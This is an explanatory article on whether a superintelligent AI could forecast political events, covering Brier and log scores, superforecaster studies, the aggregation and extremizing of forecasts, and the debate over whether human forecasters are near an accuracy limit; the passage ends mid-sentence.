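# Can a superintelligence forecast specific political events?

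## Political forecasts and how their accuracy is measured

Political forecasting means estimating how likely specific public events are before they happen, such as a government falling, two states going to war, or a president losing an election. Intelligence services, banks and newspapers have long done this informally. Since the 1980s, a small number of psychologists and political scientists have also measured how accurate such forecasts are. Their methods are now relevant to the newer question of how much better a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could forecast. Nobody has such a system to test, so any answer has to start with how well people forecast and how their accuracy can be measured.

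Suppose a commentator is asked whether the president of country X will leave office before 1 July, and replies that he "might well" go. No outcome could prove that reply wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is still on its way. A scorable forecast needs a probability, such as 20%, and a date after which "still on its way" no longer counts. It also needs a resolution rule, which fixes beforehand what will count as a yes. The rule should settle, for example, whether the president has left office if soldiers are holding him in his residence on 30 June and he has signed nothing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*,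 use a "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean. Real tournament questions have the same form, such as one from 2011, reproduced in *Compromising improves forecasting*, which asked whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012.

### Two ways to score a probability

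The Brier score of a forecast is (f − x)², the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a president will leave office and he does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster's record is the mean of these scores over many questions. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% to every question scores 0.25.

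The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better. Three forecasts of the president's departure come out like this:

| Forecast that he leaves | Brier score if he leaves | Brier score if he stays | Log score if he leaves | Log score if he stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
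| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The two scores differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong. If the first forecaster had said 1% instead of 10% and the president left, the Brier score would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score would have doubled to 4.61. For a forecast of 0%, the Brier score would have been 1, its maximum, and the log score would have been infinite, so researchers who use the log score usually raise forecasts of 0% to something like 1%. For coups and wars, which are rare but serious to miss, the choice of score can change which forecasters seem more accurate.

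Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. Someone who thinks the president has a 70% chance of leaving office can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she forecasts 70% and 0.30 if she forecasts 100%. Even if 70% is the best probability anyone could give on the evidence, the expected score is still 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the irreducible error for that evidence.

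Some contests rescale the Brier score to make it easier to read. ForecastBench is a running comparison of people with AI forecasters, which are language models that give probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure. Since March 2026 it has reported a "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that coin-flip guessing scores 50% on this index and perfect foresight scores 100%, and that the rescaling doesn't change the rankings.

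### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

If ten of 100 presidents lose office over the same six months, the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen in a given period, is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% for every president is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they give a president facing a mutinous army the same chance of losing office as one who won by a landslide. A second forecaster picks out twenty presidents he thinks are at higher risk and says 40% for each, and eight of them lose office. He says 2.5% for each of the other eighty,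 and two of them lose office. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts show which presidents are more likely to lose office.

The Brier score equals calibration error plus uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate b and equals b(1 − b), which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Neither forecaster has any calibration error. The first has no resolution and scores 0.09, while the second has a resolution of 0.0225 and scores 0.0675. The first forecaster has no skill at telling which presidents are more likely to fall, and beats the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50% only because presidents rarely fall in any given half-year.

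Base rates also change with the length of the period, and people handle this badly. If the chance of an event in one period is f and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century, whereas adding the yearly risks gives 100%.

### Difficulty, and the trouble with single cases

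A hit rate alone is a poor measure of forecasting skill because easy questions can inflate it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that anyone can collect correct forecasts by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion, and can look well calibrated by giving fair coins a 50% chance of heads. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues of which states would become declared nuclear powers, specialists were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and non-specialists in 94%. But only ten of the 126 combinations of country and time span ended in a yes, so always answering no would have been right about 92% of the time.

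The fairest baseline for a forecaster's score is the score of another forecaster who answered the same question on the same day with access to the same news. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty. With the logarithmic score, the difference is the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened. If one gave 80% and the other gave 60%, the first leads by ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29.

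A single event is very little evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. If a forecaster gives a president a 20% chance of leaving office and the president leaves, the forecast may have been poor, or this may have been the one case in five. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by one outcome. Tetlock and colleagues argue that because history happens only once, nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28%.

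One event can even reverse a ranking of forecasters. The proliferation specialists in that study gave nuclear war lower odds than the non-specialists did, and so far they have the better Brier score over the first 10 and 25 years, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Asking a large number of questions is the only protection against this, and the protection is limited. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, luck alone typically moves the number that happen four or five away from the expected 70.

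### The human standard

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the first large body of scored political forecasts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Expert Political Judgment* showed that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields. They also had trouble beating plain extrapolation of the base rate on policy changes, economic indicators and, most relevant to the president of country X, the turnover of leaders. In popular accounts, the book showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues now say that it did not show this.

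Results were more encouraging in the tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. Five university teams competed for the lowest Brier score on the kind of questions that intelligence analysts face. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. Each year it moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. It also trained forecasters, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

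Much of the rest came from combining many people's forecasts into one, called a human aggregate, using a median, a weighted average or a market price. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then moved the result away from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. This adjustment makes sense if each person has different good evidence, because the plain average is then closer to 50% than the combined evidence warrants. It didn't help with teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew with each other.

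Prediction markets produce a probability through trading. If a contract that pays $1 if the president leaves office sells for 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance that he will leave. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, combines the probabilities that its users post instead of having them trade. Mellers and colleagues report that polls of forecasters often matched or beat markets in the tournament when the forecasts were combined using the best methods, though some of these researchers helped run the winning polls.

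As for accuracy, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* offers a helpful translation. A middling forecaster in the tournament had a Brier score of about 0.16, which is what someone gets who is 80% sure every time and right 80% of the time. The best superforecasters and the project's aggregate were near 0.07, equivalent to being 93% sure and right 93% of the time. (AI Impacts prints numbers twice as large, because it uses an older form of the score that adds up the gaps for "leaves" and for "stays" and runs from 0 to 2.)

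The cleanest comparison since the tournament is by Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*. He took 108 questions that went simultaneously to 219 superforecasters and to an open website where anyone can sign up, and compared only forecasts for the same question on the same day. On the 0-to-1 scale the results were:

| | Superforecasters | Open website |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, average individual | 0.083 | 0.130 |
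| Brier score, human aggregate | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Average calibration gap | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Average probability for outcomes that happened | 74% | 68% |
| Average probability for outcomes that did not | 12% | 16% |

Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and 108 questions is a modest number even with thousands of forecasts on them. Members of the open crowd also took part casually, answering fewer than three of the questions each on average. Aggregation helped this crowd far more than it helped the superforecasters, which suggests that much of the difference between an ordinary forecaster and a very good one is error that averaging can remove. A superintelligence should therefore be compared with the aggregate of good forecasters, because beating a typical member of the public would prove little.

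Karvetski repeats the well-known claim that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the studies behind such claims, calls this a common misconception. The result concerned the project's best-performing method of aggregating forecasts, so it is little evidence of how an individual superforecaster would compare with an individual analyst.

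### How accuracy falls with the forecast horizon

The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns. Forecasts get better as the horizon shortens, because the outcome, such as whether the president of X has survived to 29 June, is known once the date arrives. The rate at which skill fades as the horizon lengthens is more interesting.

AI Impacts repeats the popular version of the finding, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Karvetski found a wider gap. The open crowd he studied had a higher average error 30 days before a question closed than the superforecasters had at any point up to 300 days before. The two accounts may well differ because they compare superforecasters with different crowds.

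Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from the Good Judgment Project's unpublished fourth-year report that follows the decline more closely. It plots how often an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were both almost perfect just before questions closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly at the level of guessing, while superforecasters were still well above it and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. But most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, and questions that stay open for more than a year may differ in kind from those that close in a month.

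There is little evidence on the accuracy of political forecasts made more than a year ahead. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that expert accuracy in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy re-examined the published scores and found a smaller decline than that phrase suggests. A set of 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which states would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They had also asked the 1997 group which countries' borders would change.

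The specialists did very well on nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score rose only from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, whereas a forecaster who knew the true 25-year base rate, 12%, and stated it every time would have scored about 0.10. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and error grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons. At 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the base rate alone. In the follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the specialists' separation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, was 0.97 on the hardest nuclear task (25 years) but 0.86 on the easiest border task (5 years). So the subject of a question can matter more than its horizon, at least for the specialists, who could draw on fairly settled knowledge about what it takes to build a bomb and why states want one.

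The samples are tiny, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say they picked slow-moving variables to give people "a sporting chance". They did not ask who would be president of the United States 25 years later, and they call it far-fetched to think anyone could predict that.

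## The case that human forecasters are already near the limit

The best-known version of this case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make this prediction particularly about teams, and especially teams that use simple automated tools.

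Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computers surpassed people at chess because the game rewards long, fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. Few real tasks are like this, they argue, and forecasting isn't one of them. A team forecasting whether a government will fall by July has weeks to think and can leave the counting and averaging to software. On this view, chance in the events themselves keeps the team from doing better. They call the error that chance leaves irreducible, and they think people are already close to it. If so, an AI system could read faster and know more than the whole team and still forecast only slightly better.

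Some tournament evidence fits the view that human forecasters are already near the limit, since averaging helped superforecasters much less than it helped a casual crowd. If a dozen careful people with different backgrounds have argued for a week and still put a president's chances at 60%, perhaps nobody could do much better.

But the essay contains no measurements on this point, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they meant to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition. Their prediction covers AI far more advanced than today's, but they don't know what comes after that, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. So the prediction applies to a superintelligence only if political events depend so much on chance that even the most capable forecaster could barely improve on human forecasts.

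### What would refute the prediction

To refute the claim that human forecasters are near the limit, an AI forecaster would have to beat a team of trained people, equipped with search engines and ordinary statistical software, on a broad set of geopolitical questions that both sides answered on the same day. Its lead would have to be large enough to matter and hold up over hundreds of questions. Beating the average individual wouldn't count, and neither would being cheaper or quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. In a strict test, the AI would therefore have to win even after the team's calibration had been corrected with a formula fitted to its past forecasts.

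They don't say how large a margin is "meaningful". One yardstick is the 0.025 gap in Brier score between the superforecasters' aggregate and the open website's in Karvetski's comparison. If an AI forecaster beat the best human team by another 0.025, the difference would be hard to call trivial.

Critics have tried to make the prediction more precise. In *AI and Its Consequences*, they gave a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI would meet this standard by beating superforecasters working without AI, or by getting a lower Brier score than Metaculus or the betting site Polymarket on a representative set of questions. These terms are easier for AI to meet than the original prediction, because any score lower than Polymarket's would count, however small the difference.

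Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, already describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, finds in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance, and parity is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Good Judgment complains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that no leading AI laboratory has accepted its invitation to a proper contest with superforecasters, whose method it describes as a team process. Good Judgment sells forecasts, but a contest with teams is the right way to test the prediction.

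The blogger Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) that he has found no decisive refutation of their claim that human forecasters are already near the limit. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI forecasters reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, that would support the claim.

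### What irreducible error means

The irreducible error in forecasting a single event is p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability given all the information the forecaster has. For many events, it is the average of p(1 − p). Even a perfect reasoner with the same information can't expect a lower Brier score.

Suppose 200 coalition governments face confidence votes this year. In 100 of them, a coalition partner has privately decided to walk out, and the government has a 90% chance of falling. In the other 100, the partner means to stay, and the chance is 10%. Someone who reads only the newspapers can't tell the two groups apart, so she gives every government a 50% chance of falling. About half of them fall, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. An insider who knows what the partners have decided forecasts 90% or 10%. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his expected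 score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Neither can do better with the information they have, so the irreducible error is 0.25 for the newspaper reader and 0.09 for the insider.

Partial information helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reporter's sources are right three times out of four about whether a partner will walk out. If they say it will, the government's chance of falling is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if they say it will stay, the chance is 30%. Her irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so her sources close only a quarter of the gap between the newspaper reader's score and the insider's.

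Calibration therefore can't show that a crowd has reached the limit. A perfectly calibrated crowd's expected Brier score always equals the mean of f(1 − f) over its forecasts f, so judged by its own probabilities, it has no error left to remove. This is true of both the newspaper reader and the insider, even though the insider knows more.

The limit also depends on what forecasters know. In the example, someone who had the insider's information and had also counted the votes in each parliament could score lower than the insider's 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute irreducible error to the "inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", which makes it sound like a fixed property of politics. There may be a floor that no additional information could lower, but it can't be identified from forecasting scores, which only measure how people did with what they knew. The evidence has to be indirect.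 If forecasters get better methods, more money or more data, and each addition improves accuracy less than the one before, the limit for that kind of information may be close.

### Small gains from better methods

Advocates of prediction markets had shown that markets usually beat polls and simple formulas. In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Goel, Reeves and two colleagues, all then at Yahoo, measured by how much. They used sport and films because thousands of games are played for every presidential election.

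For American football, they began with the home team's base rate, a 58% chance of winning. Their "win-loss" formula adds to 0.58 half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of its 16 and the visitors eight, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. It uses no information about injuries, tactics or the weather. They compared its forecasts with those from the Las Vegas betting market, the TradeSports exchange, a prize contest that had collected 1.4 million predictions, and a weekly poll of 100 people recruited online. The poll paid respondents three cents a prediction, right or wrong, and the researchers averaged the answers of those who called themselves confident.

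Goel and colleagues report square roots of the quantities used here. Squaring them gives approximately these figures for football:

| Method | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.21 | 0.029 |
| TradeSports | 0.21 | 0.036 |
| Prize contest, average | 0.22 | 0.029 |
| Online poll, average | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Win-loss formula | 0.22 | 0.020 |
| Home team's base rate | 0.24 | 0 |

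The markets predicted the final margin of a game with a typical error of 13.3 points. The win-loss formula's error was 13.7 points, about 3% worse, and the prize contest was only 1% worse than the markets. In baseball, which has its own field of statistical research, the Las Vegas market and an equivalent formula both scored about 0.24 over 19,633 games.

The results for films were similar. For 97 new releases, a popular play-money market's predictions of opening-weekend revenue were off by a factor of about 1.9, and those of a formula that used only the number of screens and the volume of web searches were off by a factor of about 2.0. Predicting the average revenue for every film would have been off by a factor of nearly seven.

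The online poll is perhaps the most striking case. Its resolution was about as good as the Las Vegas market's, and it scored worse only because its probabilities were badly calibrated. With a standard correction, a poll of people paid three cents a guess might have scored as well as a market where gamblers bet over a billion dollars a year. The poll covered a single season, so this could partly be luck, but it is what we would expect if everyone already knew most of what anyone could know.

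Daniel Reeves, one of the four researchers, returned to the study in 2026, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He now thinks that most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather, and he expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best people. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. He compares their use of forecasting as a test case to judging AI by whether it can beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. He adds in a footnote that his forecast may not hold for "an actual superintelligence", because he is talking about the next couple of years.

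Alexander replied in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He mainly objects that sport is a bad guide because leagues work hard to keep it unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, since people wouldn't watch a contest with an obvious winner. Even a large advance in forecasting will therefore look small in sport. Knowing which two teams are playing, and how good they are, cuts the error on the final margin by only 0.8 points. Switching from the formula to the market cuts it by another 0.4 points, half as much. The resolution figures give about the same ratio.

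Films are a better comparison than sports, since no league tries to keep them evenly matched. But as Alexander points out, the simple formula already takes into account whether a film is opening on three screens or several thousand. Cinemas allot screens according to how many people they expect to come, so the formula reflects a forecast by people in the industry with money at stake, and the market has to improve on that forecast.

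Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They repeated the football comparison using only games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least nine. The base rate did worse, but the formula was still only slightly less accurate than Las Vegas, with a typical error of 13.5 points against 13.2. They also noted that corrected polls, and a model based on a single issue, had beaten a well-known election market at picking winners. The football check isn't very convincing, because a team with nine wins and one with seven differ far less than a secure government and one facing a mutiny. The election comparisons are closer to the subject, but elections are among the few political events with regular polls.

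Alexander compares forecasting skill in football and geopolitics by how much forecasts improve on guessing 50% for every question. In the football data, the best forecasts improve the Brier score by 0.04. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters improve it by 0.13. They have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football data would suggest was possible.

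This is less impressive than it sounds, because most coups and wars that people ask about don't happen, and forecasting the base rate easily beats guessing 50%. If a quarter of the Metaculus questions ended in a yes, stating that base rate every time would score 0.19, and the professionals' lead over it would be about 0.07. The equivalent lead in football is about 0.03. Politics would still look more predictable than football, so the football results don't set a ceiling for it. But a wide gap between the base rate and the best people shows only how much people have already improved on the base rate. Alexander is about 70% confident that there is plenty of room for improvement beyond the best people, and he needs other arguments to support that.

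### Intelligence and long-range strategy

The room for improvement may also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that skill at processing information helps less as the forecast horizon grows. For events in the near future, more skill and more data give a large advantage over a simple rule. Further ahead, small disturbances accumulate until the best available forecast is something like the base rate, which takes hardly any skill to state. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation helps most over days to weeks.

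Barak and Edelman apply this to running companies and countries. An AI adviser could predict how a decision would affect something managers can check, such as market share. An AI chief executive would follow a long plan that it couldn't explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen after searching millions of possible continuations. They doubt that such plans would work in a world with so many unpredictable people. They think a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers would be at little disadvantage against one run entirely by AI.

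Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Members of parliament averaged about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean and heads of large firms about 0.85. Doctors averaged 1.2 but earned a third as much as the heads of large firms. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if processing power were the key to long-range decisions. This is weak evidence about forecasting. Voters and boards choose leaders for many reasons besides the accuracy of their judgement, and we can infer little about a system far outside the human range from differences among Swedish men.

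The argument about horizons is better, but it depends on how far ahead extra skill stops improving forecasts. Barak and Edelman sketch the curve rather than fit it to political data, and the contrast between long-range forecasts of nuclear weapons and of borders suggests that no single curve fits all of politics. The argument is strong that people are near the limit in forecasting who will govern a country in 2050. It is much weaker for whether the country's president will survive the next six months, and extra skill may be worth most at horizons like that.

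### The companion prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as the other area where people are close to the limit, and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. Barak and Edelman had similar doubts, and remarked that being smarter than a dog does little to help someone persuade it to give up a bone. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion against very good human opponents.

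*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said, and they remained 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation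 by 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

None of this is the task Narayanan and Kapoor named. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they give to charity willingly. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to an earlier study, in which a £20 bonus was at stake. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months they could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. The prediction as worded has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has run the experiment that would test it.

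The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that human performance at persuasion was close to the limit and that the slowness of human thought rarely matters outside games, but it mattered a great deal in these conversations. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the best people argued about as well as the AI, sentence for sentence, but lost because they couldn't say as much.

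A forecasting team is under less time pressure than a debater in a 14-minute chat, and writing faster wouldn't help it. Reading faster would help only if the team found evidence that changed the probabilities, as the coalition partners' intentions did for the insider. The persuasion result is a reason to distrust any limit inferred from the best people's performance, but it doesn't show that such evidence exists for an AI forecaster to find.

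## The case that much better forecasts are possible

A group of forecasters often knows more than its average forecast shows. Suppose three people each start with a 50% forecast that the president of country X will lose office by July. One hears that the army hasn't been paid, another that the ruling party has split, and the third that the president's family is moving money abroad. Each rightly raises her forecast to 70%, so the average is 70%. But if the three pieces of news are independent evidence, someone who had heard them all should forecast about 93%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from even to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1.

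An average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so no average could have produced that number. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out that even a weighted average doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. Satopää (2014) reviews several studies in which aggregates improved once researchers allowed them to fall outside the range of the individual forecasts.

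### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

The Good Judgment Project's adjustment, called extremizing, replaces an average forecast p with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). When a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values of a push it further from 50%. When a is 3, a forecast of 70% becomes 93%, as in the example.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why extremizing helped in the IARPA tournament. One reason is that random errors pull the average towards 50%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a person can overshoot it by at most 10 points but undershoot it by up to 90. This affects the median much less, yet extremizing improved the median too. They attribute that improvement to forecasters keeping their estimates closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Each forecaster is right to do this,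 but the group as a whole has more information than any one member, so its forecast should be more extreme.

They tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first year. For each question, they split the forecasters into a more expert and a less expert half, according to how people rated their own knowledge. The best exponent for the more expert half's average was 2.43, which lowered the Brier score by 21%. For the less expert half, the best exponent was 3.08, which lowered the score by 29%. The less expert half was less accurate than the more expert half before the correction but more accurate after it.

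These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Baron and colleagues chose each exponent using the same questions on which they then scored it. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most damage in such cases. Still, an improvement of a fifth or more is large for a formula that contains no information about politics.

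### When people share the same evidence

If all three forecasters had heard the same rumour about army pay, 70% would be the right answer and 93% would be badly overconfident. Forecasting 93% instead of 70% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50%. The correction didn't help the teams of superforecasters because their members already shared information.

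*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) tested a more careful method, meant to estimate how much of a crowd's disagreement comes from different evidence and how much from random error. For untrained people working alone, it beat every kind of averaging tested, and only about half of its advantage over a typical individual came from removing random error. The paper also tested the method on crowds of ten that included varying numbers of teammates. When nearly all ten were teammates, the method did worse than a good average, because it wrongly treated leftover random disagreement as private knowledge.

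The base rate matters too, especially for rare events. Suppose only 10% of presidents lose office in half a year, and three people with independent evidence each raise their forecast from 10% to 20%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the pooled probability is about 56%. Pushing 20% away from 50% by cubing the odds gives 1.5%, which moves the forecast in the wrong direction. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends pushing forecasts away from the base rate instead. Its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data, and did so more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

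*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the practical objection that somebody has to choose the exponent. An AI forecaster might not need one. If it had the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers, it could notice that two of them had read the same article and count that article once. The gain is probably greatest shortly before an event. Satopää and colleagues found that their method gained more from combining scattered information as the date approached, probably because late news reaches only the people who are paying attention.

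### Bias, information and noise

The same group had earlier tried to work out why superforecasters do so well. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain their model with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks a forecaster for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she has information, and her forecasts will vary with the outcome because she will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. If she mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, her forecasts will vary just as much but have no connection with the outcome, which is noise. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36% and be too high on average, which is bias.

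The researchers assume that a political event happens if all the relevant signals, past and future, add up to more than zero. A forecaster's information is the covariance between that total and her own reading of the signals, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise is any other variation in her reading, and bias is how much too high or too low her reading is on average. Nobody can separate the three in a single forecast, so the researchers estimate them from many forecasts and outcomes.

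One study compared untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 tournament questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. It recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The untrained group's Brier score was 0.19 and the superforecasters' was 0.08.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in the untrained group's expected Brier score |
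|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise, a third from lower bias and only a sixth from better information. This surprised the researchers, some of whom had described superforecasters as people who spot subtle clues that others miss. Even the tournament's training course, which they had designed to reduce bias, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

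The model doesn't fit the data closely. The percentages in the table imply a predicted score of about 0.25 for the untrained group, which actually scored 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that their noise term may be absorbing systematic errors that the model leaves out, though the model performed well on simulated data. The order of the three parts is more trustworthy than their exact shares.

A machine could remove most of the noise by making the same forecast many times and averaging the results. It could also correct a consistent bias by checking its past record. Some of the superforecasters' remaining bias looks especially easy to remove. In the last ten days before a question closed, they pushed unlikely events too close to 0%, and the researchers suspect they were gambling on small gains to finish first.

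How much would this be worth? If we put the superforecasters' figures into the model's formula, a typical individual has an expected Brier score of about 0.13. Removing all the noise and bias, with no new information, lowers it to about 0.10. Closing half the remaining gap in information as well lowers it to about 0.07. (These figures are useful only for comparison with each other, because the model overestimates the superforecasters' error too.)

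But aggregating human forecasts already removes a lot of noise. In the later study, averaging untrained people's forecasts improved their expected score by 0.07 through noise reduction, though added bias and lost information offset 0.02 of that gain. A superintelligence whose only advantage was less noise would therefore beat an individual superforecaster by more than it beat a good aggregate. To beat the aggregate by a lot, it would need better information.

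The model doesn't show how much better information is available today, because its omniscient forecaster knows future signals as well as past ones, including a quarrel that hasn't yet broken out in the president's cabinet. The gap between 0.60 and 1 includes both evidence that a better reader could find today and evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### Alexander's estimates

In an August 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasts could improve, using a scale loosely based on Metaculus's comparison of people with AI. An average person scores about 0, guessing 50% every time scores −20, the best AI forecasters score about 30, and professional human forecasters score about 35. He gives 40 to 50 to Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, and 100 to perfect foresight. He then asks how high the best possible AI would score if its lead over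 people matched some lead we already know about.

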